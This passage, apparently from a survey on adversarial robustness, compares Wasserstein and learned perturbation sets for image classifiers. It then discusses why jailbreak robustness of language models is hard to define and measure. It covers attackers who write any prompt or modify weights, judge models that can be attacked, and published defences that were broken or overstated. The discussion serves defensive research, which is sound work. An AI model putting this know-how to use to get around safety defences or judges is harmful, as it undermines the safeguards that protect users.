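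The Wasserstein ball was meant to fit human judgement better than a norm ball does, by assigning small distances to small shifts. At the radii used on CIFAR-10, it excludes even a one-pixel shift, and larger radii again admit images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Suppose the digit has 100 white pixels and the edit moves ten of them eight pixels to the left, taking the upper stroke from one side to the other. Moving 10% of the mass eight pixels gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.8. Shifting the whole digit one pixel to the right gives a distance of 1. Any Wasserstein ball around this 3 that contains the shifted digit therefore also contains the 5.

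The 5 by 5 window rules out that edit, but it can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones in general, because a small gap in a stroke may distinguish two digits.

If anything, the Wasserstein ball makes the assumption about attackers less plausible. An attacker who controls the pixels has no reason to preserve total brightness or limit how far it moves, and one who places stickers or shines lights can't redistribute brightness within a photograph. The case for using it to measure progress is also weaker than for norm balls, which have a common leaderboard, more thorough attacks and certificates at more useful sizes.

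Learned sets do more to reduce the mismatch with meaning, at least for changes that someone has recorded. If the training pairs show real rooms under different lights, the set contains approximations of real lighting, and researchers can measure how close they are. But nothing comparable keeps harmful changes out, and at the full radius some shadows hide the objects. Learned sets also partly answer the objection that similarity of meaning cannot be formally specified. The generator is an exact mathematical object, so researchers can state and sometimes prove a claim about everything it produces, but people still have to judge whether its outputs mean the same as the original.

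Fog and evening light occur without an attacker, so the relevant aim for learned sets is to find rare failures. It then matters how often conditions come close to the worst case. To help assess this, the table applies the break-even formula to three results from earlier sections, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Comparison | Lost on ordinary inputs | Gained in the worst case | Break-even share of worst cases |
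|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein training or ordinary training, CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 | 12.2 | 53.4 | 19% |
| Attacks or random samples from the learned set, CIFAR-10 corruptions, radius 10.2 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 2% |
| Attacks on the learned set or real photographs, room lighting, radius 17 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 30% |

In the last two rows, "ordinary inputs" means real corruptions and real lighting. In the corruption experiment, searching for attacks barely lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so even a small chance of near-worst conditions justifies it. In the lighting experiment, it is justified only if nearly a third of all scenes have the worst lighting the generator can produce. At the median radius, the gain is only 1.4 points and the required share rises to 71%. Wasserstein training is justified only if about one input in five comes from an attacker who uses this threat model. These shares are only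 as reliable as the attacks used to estimate them, and a designer who considers worst-case errors especially harmful would accept a lower share.

Learned perturbation sets are less useful for measuring progress, because scores from different generators aren't comparable and the smoothing certificates need the original image.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest instead that researchers collect many families of changes that preserve content, leave some out of training and test on those. This gives no worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't require a single formula for meaning, and a weak attack is less likely to inflate the results.

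### Language models and inputs without a reference

All the sets so far start from an original input x with a known label. This makes sense for an image classifier, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and getting the answer "dog" isn't an attack. For language models, the central safety requirement is usually that the model never produces certain harmful outputs. An attacker may write any prompt, so there is no original to stay close to and no natural S(x).

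In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. They describe the norm ball as a necessary but insufficient test that let researchers compare methods. Without a limit of this kind, it is hard to tell whether one attack is stronger than another or how much a defence has achieved. Sometimes the attacker may also modify the model itself. That would be a trivial way to make an image classifier fail, but it is a realistic concern when developers publish a model's weights and want to keep it from giving dangerous help.

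Success is also difficult to define. A wrong label is easy to count, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and people without specialist knowledge may be unable to judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Researchers often ask another language model to decide. Rando and colleagues note that such judges make mistakes, can be attacked, and may favour a defence that filters outputs the way they do. Some outputs also meet a simple definition of "harmful" without revealing anything new, as when a user asks the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied.

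Evaluating a defence also requires judgement, because a test has to measure helpfulness as well as safety. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by most measures but useless. Proofs that a defence works usually rely on an agreed set of attacks and a formal loss, and neither exists here. Developers therefore train against known attacks or add separate filters, and Rando and colleagues observe that the first evaluations of several such defences overestimated their strength.

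Researchers may also be less likely to catch flawed defences for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences for earlier models. It expects fewer such checks for language models because they are expensive to run and existing attacks are inefficient, so many groups will lack the resources or the incentive. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a published result impossible to reproduce.

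The paper takes the leaderboards for image classifiers as its example. These fixed the attack settings in advance and excluded defences that were too obscure to evaluate reliably. A comparable test for language models would have to fix things that real users can vary, such as the prompts, the number of attempts or the outputs that count as failures. Researchers could then compare defences and refute false claims, but a good score would apply only within those limits.
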